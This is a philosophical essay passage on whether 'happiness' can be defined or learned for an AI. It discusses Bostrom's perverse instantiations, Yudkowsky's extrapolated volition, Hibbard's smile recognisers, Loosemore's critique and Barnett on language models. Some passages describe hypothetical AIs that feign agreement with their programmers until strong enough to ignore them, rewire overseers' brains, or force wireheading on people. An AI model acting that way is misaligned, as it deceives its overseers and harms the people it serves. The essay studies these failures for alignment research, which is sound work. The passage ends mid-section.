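Bostrom calls these results "perverse instantiations", meaning that they satisfy the stated goal in ways that violate the programmers' intentions. In the first two, the smile was plainly a bad proxy, because nobody thinks that a paralysed face is what matters about a smile. But a hedonist could say that the electrodes gave the programmers exactly what they should have wanted. According to a summary of Bostrom's argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the results seem perverse "to us".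 That is enough to call the paralysed smiles a failure, but people disagree about whether Oscar's life is good, and they need a view on that before they can call the electrodes a failure.

A poor definition can also work well for years. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the same book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being delightful and making money. It gets better at this as it becomes more capable, until it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. Until then, the sponsor had no reason to think about whether pleasure from an electrode should count as happiness.

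Bostrom's series skips the problem of how to write "happiness" in computer code at all, since programming languages have no such term. Defining happiness as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" doesn't help, because a programmer would have to define those words too, all the way down to operations on the computer's memory. This now seems less of an obstacle, because language models use the word fluently without anyone having written such a definition. But many fluent speakers disagree about whether Oscar is happy, so fluency does not settle the question.

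Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent machine might know what its programmers meant. But he argues that its goal would still be to make people happy, and that it would consider what they meant only so far as that helped. It might even pretend to share their intentions until it was strong enough to ignore them. Richard Loosemore, a critic mentioned in the IEET summary, argues that this assumes a kind of AI that developers need not build. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one commenter suggests telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argues that a machine that can understand "make ten paperclips" should understand the rest.

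These objections to the paralysed smiles are fair, because a machine that can follow people's intentions will not freeze their faces. But the ministry's officials wrote their instruction before anyone had imagined Oscar, so they may have had no intention about him. When they see him, they may disagree with one another.

In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how this conversation usually goes. Someone proposes that we *just* train an AI to value smiling faces. After hearing the objections, they move to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to an AI that does what they mean, with each proposal seeming less simple than the last.

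### Adding conditions

The ministry's officials are still at the stage of "Make us happy", so they start adding conditions to exclude Oscar.

The officials begin by banning electrodes, and the system switches to a drug or to a genetic change that has the same effect. If they ban everything that acts directly on the brain, they also ban antidepressants and the stimulation that calmed Helen Mayberg's depressed patient. They will probably want an exception for medicine, which requires them to decide how good a mood has to be before it no longer needs treatment. Matthis Synofzik and his patient disagreed on that question. The ban works only if the officials have already decided that relieving misery is worthwhile and that raising mood further isn't.

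Someone then proposes that happiness must have natural causes. This would include some cases very like Oscar's, since opium comes from a poppy and a rare kind of epileptic seizure produces bliss without surgery. It would also exclude the joy of hearing recorded music through a hearing aid. If "natural" instead meant "normal", so that pleasure counted when it came from the activities that usually produce it, implants would qualify once everyone had had them for three generations. The officials seem to be using "natural" for the familiar sources of pleasure they approve of, and they would have to defend that approval directly.

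Another proposal is that happiness must rest on true beliefs. Fred Feldman has worked out a careful version of this idea, truth-adjusted hedonism, although he doesn't build it into the meaning of "happy". He amends hedonism so that pleasure taken in something true is worth more than the same amount of pleasure taken in something false. Suppose false pleasures count for a tenth of their amount. A man who takes ten units of pleasure in his friends' love then gains ten units of value if they love him, but only one if they are pretending. The theory explains what is wrong with life in Nozick's machine, and it still treats pleasure as the only thing good in itself, since a truth that nobody enjoys adds nothing.

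But truth-adjusted hedonism may count Oscar's pleasure at full value. If he takes pleasure in the sensation he is having, he takes pleasure in something true, because he really is having it. The theory can also seem harsh. If a dying woman is comforted by the false belief that her son is on his way, it counts that comfort at only a tenth of its value. People will disagree about whether this is right, and they could also disagree about whether a tenth is the correct fraction.

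Feldman has another version that might exclude Oscar. It adjusts the value of a pleasure according to whether its object *deserves* to have pleasure taken in it. Pleasure in a great discovery could then count for much more than pleasure in a tingling in the head. But somebody has to judge what the tingling deserves, which is close to the question the officials started with.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner leaves more of this judgement to the person whose life it is. On his account, a person is doing well if she is happy with her life and her happiness is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. She must not be badly mistaken about her circumstances, and nobody must have manipulated her into the values she uses to judge them. Oscar doesn't meet these conditions because he can't judge his life at all.

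Ruth, a hypothetical retired surgeon, reads all the research on stimulation, spends months with people who have implants and waits five years before deciding. She chooses an implant that is weaker than Oscar's and leaves her able to think. Every morning she considers her life in bed and approves of it. Ruth appears to meet Sumner's conditions. An official who still thinks her life is empty could say that she isn't *really* informed, but unless he can name a fact she has missed, he is only disagreeing with her about what is valuable.

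Ruth's approval also raises a problem about timing. She first approved of the implant before the current could affect her brain, but after the operation the current may be producing her approval. Most of us would say that the woman with the electrode in her thalamus was speaking for herself when she asked for help, but not when she demanded the stimulator back. To write that judgment into a rule, the officials would have to distinguish manipulation from influences that merely change a person's mind.

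The officials might instead require a varied life. That excludes Oscar, whose days are all alike, but the system can easily meet the requirement by giving him a thousand different pleasures in rotation. In a passage the IEET summary quotes, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who share almost all human values but are much harder to bore. They might use most of their computing power to replay a single best experience with slightly different pixel colours. Each replay is different, but not in a way most people care about. A monk who has said the same prayers for forty years would fail the requirement. To keep the monk and exclude the aliens, the officials have to say which differences in a life are worth having and how much they matter.

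Eventually someone suggests asking for "true happiness". Every official signs, because each thinks the wording supports their own view of the implant. The instruction shows that the officials don't want every pleasant state to count, but it leaves the system to work out which ones they would reject.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a general reason to distrust lists of principles like these. Suppose we could write everything people care about as a sum:

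U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, and each term measures one thing that matters to people, such as freedom from pain or the company of friends. The number 245 is only an example, and Yudkowsky admits that human psychology doesn't run on a formula. Someone who gives a machine ten principles has supplied at best ten rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀, of the first ten terms. Even if the copies were good, the machine would ignore every term from U₁₁ on. It might, for example, keep people from harm by restricting their liberty. The officials use their conditions to add missing terms one by one, but they notice a missing term only when someone thinks of a case where it matters.

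### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's own proposal in that paper is to stop listing principles and have the machine work out what people would want under better conditions. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request, but it wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

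The proposal extends this to much harder choices and to the whole of humanity. The machine would estimate humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky defines in several clauses:

- *Knew more:* people's wishes should not rest on factual mistakes, such as Fred's about the boxes.
- *Thought faster:* they should have time to find better plans. Someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler one.
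- *Were more the people we wished we were:* Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred while believing that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he would be horrified by the wish once his hatred faded, it should not count.
- *Had grown up farther together:* the machine should allow for how people would influence one another, and not imagine each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.
- *Converges and coheres:* the machine should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where it can't predict them. This is not a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent.
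- *Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish:* people's views about which of their desires should count also matter, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what they would want.

This is a much better instruction than "Make us happy". The ministry would not need to know in advance whether Oscar's life is good, and people who care about discoveries or real friends could expect those wishes to count. Yudkowsky also wants the procedure to be slower to impose things than to prevent them. If our wiser future selves greatly valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, we shouldn't fill our lives with it on that basis, though perhaps we should stop anyone from destroying it. The same caution would count against giving everyone an implant just because some future version of humanity would approve. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the machine should stop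 and ask its programmers, or shut down safely.

The implant is a hard case even for this procedure. Suppose the procedure has to work out whether Ruth would want an implant if she knew more, including how it feels. If she can learn this only by trying it, the experience may also make her crave it, because electrical stimulation can increase wanting without increasing liking. If the imagined Ruth tries the current and then asks for more, her request could reflect what she learned or an addiction the procedure gave her. If the procedure keeps the experience from her, a hedonist can object that she is choosing in ignorance. The procedure's designers must therefore specify which changes to a mind count as learning and which count as damage.

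The clause about being the people we wish we were will sometimes help. If Ruth has always wanted not to depend on a machine, the procedure can discount her craving. But someone else may always have dreamed of endless bliss, and the same clause would strengthen his wish for the implant.

Yudkowsky recognises that the programmers can't avoid making some of these choices, because they have to supply a satisfactory definition of volition before the machine can look for a better one. He thinks that different starting definitions might all lead to much the same result, or might settle on different ones. He also shows that calling a procedure "extrapolation" doesn't make it reasonable, by imagining one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. We reject that procedure because we already have some idea of what it means to respect a person's wishes.

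He also warns against using extrapolated volition in ordinary life, because people are too ready to interfere with others "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should normally settle the matter. An official who had read about the idea would therefore have no excuse for operating on people who refused.

A hedonist would instead object that, by using a person's informed wishes as the standard, the ministry has already assumed that pleasure is not the only thing that counts.

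### What definitions can do

Definitions are still useful in everyday work. A hospital testing a treatment for depression can define happiness as the patient's own score out of ten without deciding whether a wirehead could be truly happy. Similarly, the law sets the age of adulthood at 18. A person's judgement doesn't suddenly improve on that birthday, but courts need a line, and 18 is good enough.

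A stipulated definition of this kind can be clear and useful. It works because somebody chose it for a limited purpose and can change it when it goes wrong. If patients in a trial began giving themselves ten out of ten because they were drunk, the researchers would stop trusting the scores. They could not decide this from the definition alone, so they would have to rely on knowing what they wanted the scores for.

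A more ambitious reply is that pleasure may be a real psychological kind, with a boundary for scientists to discover. People used the word "gold" for centuries before chemists found out what gold is made of. That discovery did not depend on anyone's values, and it explained why fool's gold, which looks much the same, is a different substance. Brain research might do the same for pleasure, and Kent Berridge's work on liking may be a start.

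If so, Yudkowsky's argument applies more narrowly than it first seems to. "True happiness" could be an unnatural category while "pleasure" is a natural one. Scientists could then show that a person who keeps pressing a button feels no pleasure, whatever anyone thinks of the way he lives. That would help a great deal in deciding whether a particular wirehead is happy, at least for people who use "happy" to mean feeling pleasure.

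But even a perfect theory of pleasure would not establish that the ministry should aim at pleasure. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom imagines an AI with hedonism as its goal that fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged in the best way to produce pleasure. Better science would help this AI make purer hedonium, and someone horrified by the result could not object that the AI had misunderstood "pleasure". Scientists might also find that the brain process they had identified as pleasure sometimes occurs without conscious feeling, as Berridge thinks liking can. Hedonists would then have to decide whether unfelt pleasure is good for anyone, which the discovery could not settle.

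The best reply accepts that values help to draw the boundary but denies that this makes the reasoning circular. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts by asking how anyone could learn a final goal, a goal they pursue for its own sake. Learning means correcting mistakes, so the learner needs a standard for judging the goal. But then that standard seems to have been the real goal all along. Petersen replies that a person can start with a vague goal and make it more specific by seeking coherence among their beliefs and desires, without treating any of them as beyond question.

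He gives the example of a machine that has to maximise paperclips. Its instruction doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether 20-nanometre paperclips that could never hold paper do. If its goal turned out both to require and to forbid the tiny ones, the machine would have to use its other beliefs and goals to resolve the conflict.

Checking a goal for coherence can also show that something is wrong with it. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. We don't need a new moral principle to see that her plans conflict.

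The ministry's officials can reason about happiness in the same way. Their ban on electrodes conflicted with their approval of Mayberg's treatment, so they stopped treating electrodes as the problem and began to ask what else Oscar lacked. They made progress without assuming the answer. Yudkowsky would agree, since he says that unnatural categories aren't worthless and that moral arguments exist to draw and redraw their boundaries.

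Coherence won't necessarily lead everyone to the same conclusions. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Petersen is more hopeful, because he thinks a superintelligence's other beliefs would lead it to behave ethically. But a consistent hedonist and a consistent critic of hedonism could each answer every objection and still disagree about Ruth.

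Suppose the officials argue for several years and agree that pleasure counts as happiness only if the person can still get out of bed, see her friends and give up the implant whenever she likes. They would be right to write this down, because their successors would know what they had decided and the system would have a much better instruction. But if a new minister thought that Ruth should count as happy, showing him the definition would not help. He would want to know why they had chosen it, and they would have to explain what they thought was missing from her life.

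## Whether the concept can be learned from examples

The officials can't define happiness in a way that satisfies the new minister, but they could show him people whom everyone in the room considers happy. Most of us recognise happiness in a friend without a definition of it. The ministry might therefore collect thousands of examples of happy and unhappy people and train the system to infer the boundary between them.

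### Hibbard's recognisers and the molecular smiley faces

Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) proposed giving machines far more intelligent than people a learned concept of human happiness. Hibbard distrusted written laws such as Isaac Asimov's rules for robots because laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a machine would search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the trained recognisers into more powerful machines as fixed values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it.

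Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since the average would rise without them. He thought the machine should instead value people as a mother values her children, giving the most attention to those who need it most.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of "technical failure", in which a program runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers expected. A neural network that has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a real smile. A superintelligent machine that took its values from this network could fill the galaxy with smiley faces the size of molecules.

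Hibbard (2006) objected that June in a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers*. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers that are more accurate than people, and tiny pictures will not fool these recognisers. His web page *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, because the story involves a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

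Yudkowsky (2006) answered in the same email thread that the problem applied to supervised learning in general, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, so Hibbard couldn't escape it by promising a better algorithm. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had described particular failures but had not shown a general problem.

### Telling two things apart and putting them in the right class

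Two years later, in *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to show the general problem. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a face. Even a very simple program can compare two images pixel by pixel and detect that they differ. But the program also has to decide whether the difference matters, and the images don't contain that information.

His example is the *Mona Lisa*. Someone sorting paintings would say that she is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard would refuse to count a molecular smiley as a smile, because he knows what he wants his machine to do. Both people can see what is in front of them, but they draw the boundary of "smile" in different places because they use the word for different purposes. The machine is given only the pictures they labelled, not those purposes.

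A machine could distinguish smileys from faces without error and still have learned a class that includes both, which answers the charge of contradiction. Hibbard could reply that a recogniser isn't more accurate than people if it classifies smileys as nobody would. That is fair, but the engineers can measure accuracy only on the cases they have. If these are all photographs of ordinary people, they can't infer from a perfect score what the recogniser will do with a molecule.

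Yudkowsky illustrates this with an old story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half the photographs, and it classified the other half correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

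The story may be untrue. In a note in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 reprint of the book chapter, Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't find a first-hand report. The philosopher Colin Allen, whose response appears with the reprint, remembers hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and doubts that it offers engineers any practical advice.

The story is a useful warning, whether or not it happened. The researchers kept back half of their photographs for testing, but this didn't help because those photographs had the same weather as the rest. The ministry's examples would have a similar flaw. If nobody in them has an electrode, neither training nor testing will show how the system classifies people who do.

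### Letting people correct the recogniser

Hibbard also complained that he had already replaced the idea Yudkowsky was attacking. In a 2004 paper, which he quotes in his message, he had proposed two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced by people's agreement. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first recognises. Engineers would no longer finalise the first set, so people could keep correcting it as the world changed.

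Yudkowsky thought this only moved the difficulty. The machine might mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. To rule this out, it would need to distinguish real agreement from an imitation, and "real agreement" is another category it would have to learn from examples.

The email thread also reached wireheading itself. Hibbard had challenged his critics to find a fault in a machine that met six conditions:

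- It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how to do so.
- It values a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it never gains by killing someone miserable.
- It combines people's happiness by averaging or a similar method, so that it doesn't gain merely by changing how many people there are.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and so concentrates on people who need help.
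- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It models how people affect one another's happiness.

Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber, replied that such a machine would find everyone's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction. Most people, he said, wouldn't recognise this in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on, but do recognise it in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation. A machine that had learned from people to recognise satisfaction would make the same judgements.

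This is a good answer for Oscar, who does none of those things, because Hibbard has switched from examples of happiness to examples of satisfaction with life. Most English speakers would probably call Oscar happy if they believed that he felt wonderful, so a recogniser trained on the label "happy" might include him, while one trained on "satisfied with life" would probably leave him out. In choosing the label, the officials make much the same choice as they did in writing definitions. The new label still doesn't settle the case of Ruth, the surgeon who approves of her life in bed every morning. Some people would say she was satisfied, and others would say she had given up.

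Powell also said that he would never switch on people's pleasure centres, because he cares about what people say they want. Hibbard's machine, he argued, would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that people express their emotions in important part through what they say. That would give the machine a reason to take into account someone's refusal of an implant. But the same person might thank it every day after the operation, and the machine would have to learn from the examples how much weight to give the earlier refusal.

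Continual relearning doesn't help here and may do harm. Hibbard wanted the recogniser to keep relearning as people's ways of expressing happiness changed. If the ministry's system had already given implants to half the population, half of its teachers would be wireheads, and they might teach it that Oscar is the happiest man in the country.

### What ten examples leave open

Yudkowsky supports his case with a counting argument, which a small example illustrates. Suppose the ministry's system detects only four things about a person: a smiling face, a cheerful voice, a relaxed posture and company. Each is either present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible cases. A concept of happiness is a rule that sorts each case into "happy" or "not happy". Each of the 16 cases can be sorted either way, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible concepts.

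The officials label ten different cases and make no mistakes. Each of the remaining six cases could fall inside or outside the concept, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts still fit the officials' labels.

Now suppose people also differ in a fifth respect, whether an electrode caused their mood. Nobody in the examples had an electrode. There are 32 possible cases, and the same ten labels leave 22 of them unlabeled.

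| Features | Possible cases | Possible concepts | Concepts left after ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | 65,536 | 64 |
| Five | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 4,194,304 |

Half of the four million remaining concepts count a smiling, cheerful, relaxed person with company and an electrode as happy, and the other half don't. Labelling more people without electrodes won't change this split. Even if the officials labelled all 16 cases without an electrode, 65,536 concepts would still fit the labels, and they would disagree only about people with electrodes.

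For real images, the number of possible concepts is enormous. Yudkowsky considers a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels. With 65,536 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each new labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts, but even a billion labels would leave an astronomically large number.

But these numbers don't show that learning will fail. The same arithmetic would imply that no program could learn to recognise cats from photographs, and many programs do. The arithmetic assumes that every concept is equally likely, while real learning methods favour some over others. Most of the four million concepts are bizarre, such as one on which smiling people are happy unless they are relaxed, alone and free of electrodes. A method that prefers simpler rules won't choose them.

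Suppose the system considers only rules that list features a person must have or must lack. Each of the four original features can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules. Ten well-chosen labels can reduce them to one, say "a smiling face and a cheerful voice". When the fifth feature is added, two rules fit the same labels, instead of the four million possible without this restriction. They are the original rule and the original with "and no electrode" added.

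Yudkowsky would agree, since he says that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of "inductive bias", meaning a method's tendency to favour some concepts over others that fit the examples equally well. He worries that the bias may not match what the user has in mind. In the small example, a system that prefers shorter rules will leave the electrode out of its rule, because it doesn't help explain any of the labels. The system will then count a cheerful, smiling wirehead as happy. A hedonist among the officials might like that result, but none of the officials chose it.

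They could correct it with a single labelled example of a smiling, cheerful person with an electrode, which would eliminate one of the two rules. But they can supply that example only if they agree on its label.

### When people have not drawn the boundary

The molecular smileys and Oscar therefore present different problems. Everyone agrees that a molecule isn't a happy person, so a system that counts it as one has learned the wrong boundary. Engineers can try to fix this with better examples or a better learning method. But if people haven't decided whether Oscar counts, even a perfect learner would have no boundary to copy.

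*Magical Categories* describes both problems, although it is best known for the smileys. In it, Yudkowsky returns to Terri Schiavo, whose family fought over her feeding tube. He imagines showing an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. No ancient Greek lay in a hospital, still breathing, with much of her brain destroyed. The question of whether to let such a person die had never influenced how anyone sorted the living from the dead, so the AI couldn't infer an answer from the pictures, however well it learned.

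Property law once lacked a boundary that people later drew. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, recalls that American law used to give landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes were invented, this meant that every flight across the country trespassed on thousands of properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, with Justice Douglas writing that "common sense revolts at the idea" of the trespass suits the old rule would allow.

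A system trained on every property dispute before the aeroplane might have learned the old rule perfectly and then used it to ground all air traffic. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed right because it allowed a new form of travel and did landowners very little harm. People could see this because they knew why ownership mattered to them, and a list of past verdicts doesn't contain those reasons.

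This suggests that Yudkowsky's point about the Greeks is too strong if the examples include more than pictures. Ancient writers argued about what makes a life worth living and what the living owe to the dead. Their arguments would be relevant to Schiavo's case, though they wouldn't decide it. Similarly, a system that had read why people value pleasure, work and friendship would have some basis for judging Oscar's case. But these reasons conflict in his case because he has given up nearly everything except pleasure, whereas landowners gave up almost nothing when aeroplanes began to pass overhead.

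Some unfamiliar cases still fall within a boundary we already have. Sotala quotes the psychologists Roseman and Smith on a man who wants to clone himself and believes he has lost the chance. Nobody has been in that position, but we can predict that he will be sad, because sadness follows from the loss of something valued. A system that had learned this pattern could get the case right without having seen it.

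Sotala warns that people's choices can be misleading examples of their preferences. In one psychological task, children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only two. A system that treated every choice as a preference would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Sotala also cites Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, and tentatively proposes that a value learner should focus on what people like.

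That would be sensible for the woman who couldn't stop turning the dial of her stimulator. But it doesn't settle Oscar's case, because he likes his state very much, while many people looking at him dislike the thought of it. Sotala proposes that values are concepts to which people attach good or bad feelings, so the officials' horror is also evidence of what they value, and the system would still need to know whose feelings to go by.

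### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Loosemore (2014) makes a stronger version of Hibbard's charge of contradiction in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title comes from a scenario the psychologist Gary Marcus described in *The New Yorker*, in which an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. This machine can easily recognise faces, and it could also accurately predict people's objections to the drip.

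Loosemore thinks that nobody can describe such a machine consistently. It has to be so intelligent that people can't stop it, and yet it concludes that benevolence could mean forcing something on people violently against their will. If a person seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains and keeping them in bottles, we would question that person's sanity. Loosemore sees no reason to call the same proposal superintelligent when a machine makes it. His argument has four steps:

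1. An intelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut long calculations short.
2. When its programmers protest that the drip isn't what they meant, the protest is evidence that its reasoning *has* gone wrong.
3. A machine that continues anyway must be treating its conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
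4. No coherent machine could know that it is fallible and also follow this doctrine.

He predicts that a machine with this flaw would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

Loosemore also considers a machine with "checking code" that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned in 2011 that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with them before the rewiring. In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says that Yudkowsky assumes, without saying so, that efficiency overrides every other instruction, and that a designer could give efficiency a lower priority.

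Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replies to arguments like this that the genie knows, but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) explains this to mean that the machine pursues exactly the goal its programmers wrote, and doesn't act on what they had intended to write unless they managed to make that part of the goal.

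A passage from MIRI that Barnett quotes draws a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex led to reproduction. People who learn this keep the desires evolution gave them, and don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Bensinger's reply defeats the second step of Loosemore's argument. A bailiff may know that a family is desperate to stay in its home and evict them anyway, without reasoning badly. He learns nothing new from their protests, and his orders haven't changed. Likewise, if the machine's goal is to maximise pleasure, the programmers' protests aren't evidence that the drip would fail to produce pleasure. They would be evidence of a mistake only if the goal were to do what the programmers meant.

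Loosemore is right that engineers could try to build a machine with that goal, and that people shouldn't assume every AI will have a single explicit goal and a logical engine for pursuing it. He prefers a design in which many weak constraints together shape what the system does, as he thinks they do in the human brain, and points out that about seven billion people already work this way. People do show that intelligence can be flexible and sensitive to context, but they often keep doing things they know someone objects to.

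If the ministry's system had to check with the officials before operating on anyone, it would describe Ruth and ask whether this was what they had meant. Some would say yes and others no, even though the system had neither misunderstood nor ignored them.

### What language models have changed

Machines no longer have much trouble with the molecular smileys. If someone asks a language model whether a tiny smiley face is a happy person, it will answer no and usually give a sensible explanation. Nobody had to define happiness or label pictures of molecules for the model to get this right.

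Barnett argues that such abilities should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He says they never expected a superintelligence to have trouble *understanding* human values, but he remembers them treating "value identification" as a serious obstacle. By this he means producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. The function must give answers that people can see and use, because a machine could understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent.

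Barnett claims that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, came close to providing this. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended, even when that differed slightly from their instructions. He contrasts it with a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* to show how an AI might go wrong. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps going until the room floods. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail badly at tasks like this. Programmers could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function they need. They would still face the separate problem of making a powerful AI care about those answers.

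Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences rather than its predictions. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of thinking such prediction would be hard, and that his own claim was about having an explicit function that people could use.

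*Magical Categories* gives Barnett some support. Yudkowsky writes that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", and that no training data could fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". That sounds like a prediction about what machines can learn from data, and language models have learned more than it suggests they could. However, Yudkowsky was discussing how to convey the boundary to a machine that would then *act* on it, and a model's correct answer about smileys doesn't show that its own behaviour follows the same boundary.

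Other commenters on Barnett's post disagreed about how useful the answers are. One summarised his position as a very short instruction to a future AI to call GPT and ask it what's good. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. A third replied that the stranger would be slower than the AI and would know little about the decision, whereas engineers could build a language model into the AI and give it access to all of the AI's reasoning. This is an advantage over the stranger, but the model could still share any uncertainty or confusion the stranger has about Oscar.

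Commenters also disagreed about whether a model's predictions and preferences are separate. Stephen McAleese pointed out that engineers often train a model to follow human preferences using a second "reward model", which starts as a copy of the language model and so should contain all of the language model's knowledge. Vojta Kovarik granted that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the problem had always been whether a much more powerful AI would care about them *robustly*, which would require applying them correctly in new situations and continuing to do so when it pursued its goals much harder.

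### Testing a model on Oscar

All of this evidence concerns the danger that a system will learn the wrong boundary. In familiar cases, where people largely agree, language models have made that danger much smaller than it looked in 2008. They also learn from a wider range of examples. Hibbard's recogniser would have learned from faces and voices, in which electrodes never appeared. A language model's training data includes science fiction about wireheads and arguments about experience machines, so the fifth feature in the counting example varies in that data.

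This also makes good answers harder to interpret. A model may classify the molecular smiley correctly because it has learned the concept of happiness, or because its training data included Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard. To tell which, researchers would need cases that nobody has written about but that people agree on. The example of the man who has lost his chance to clone himself comes close to meeting both conditions.

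They would also need to change the wording in two ways. Replacing "electrode" with "implant", or "Oscar" with "Anna", shouldn't affect whether someone is happy. If a model changes its answer, it has probably learned something about the words instead of the case. But asking whether Oscar "is happy", "is doing well" or "has a good life" should produce different answers, because people treat these as different questions. In Kneer and Haybron's experiments, most people thought that a contented slave owner was as happy as a kind doctor, but that his life was not as good. A model that gave the same verdict under every wording would be wrong about how people use these words.

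When people disagree, it isn't even clear what a correct answer would be. The wellbeing model in the AI Safety Book learned from human ratings to give each situation a single score. But an average can hide disagreement, as Kneer and Haybron showed for the first study of *True Happiness*. The morally bad characters scored 0.85 points lower than the good ones only because about a third of the participants marked them down, by an implied average of about 2.6 points. A model that learned to predict the average rating for a bad character would give a score too low for the majority, who thought his morals made no difference, and much too high for the minority, who thought they mattered a great deal.

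The ministry could get a number for Oscar in the same way. If half of his raters gave him a seven and half a one, the model might learn to give him a four. The system could then compare his implant with the housing programme using a score that none of the raters would accept.

A better model would report the disagreement instead of averaging it. It could tell the officials that most people call Oscar happy when they believe he feels wonderful, that many of the same people would hate to live as he does, and that people disagree even more about Ruth. That would be accurate, and better informed than the account most officials could give. If the officials then asked the model to choose, it might well do so, but its choice would come from how its developers trained it or from the wording of the question, because the people it learned from had not agreed on an answer.

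## What maximising happiness does at the boundary, and what limits the damage

An arbitrary verdict on Oscar would do little harm if there were only one Oscar, because recording him as happy would barely change the national average. But the ministry's system has to make people as happy as possible. If it gives Oscar a very high score, it can raise everyone else's score by making them like him. If it does, a case that was too rare to matter when the officials wrote their instruction will describe most of the population.

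People agree about happiness in ordinary life because its signs usually occur together. The option that scores highest on one sign often lacks the others, so a search for the highest score tends to end at a boundary case.

### Where the signs of happiness separate

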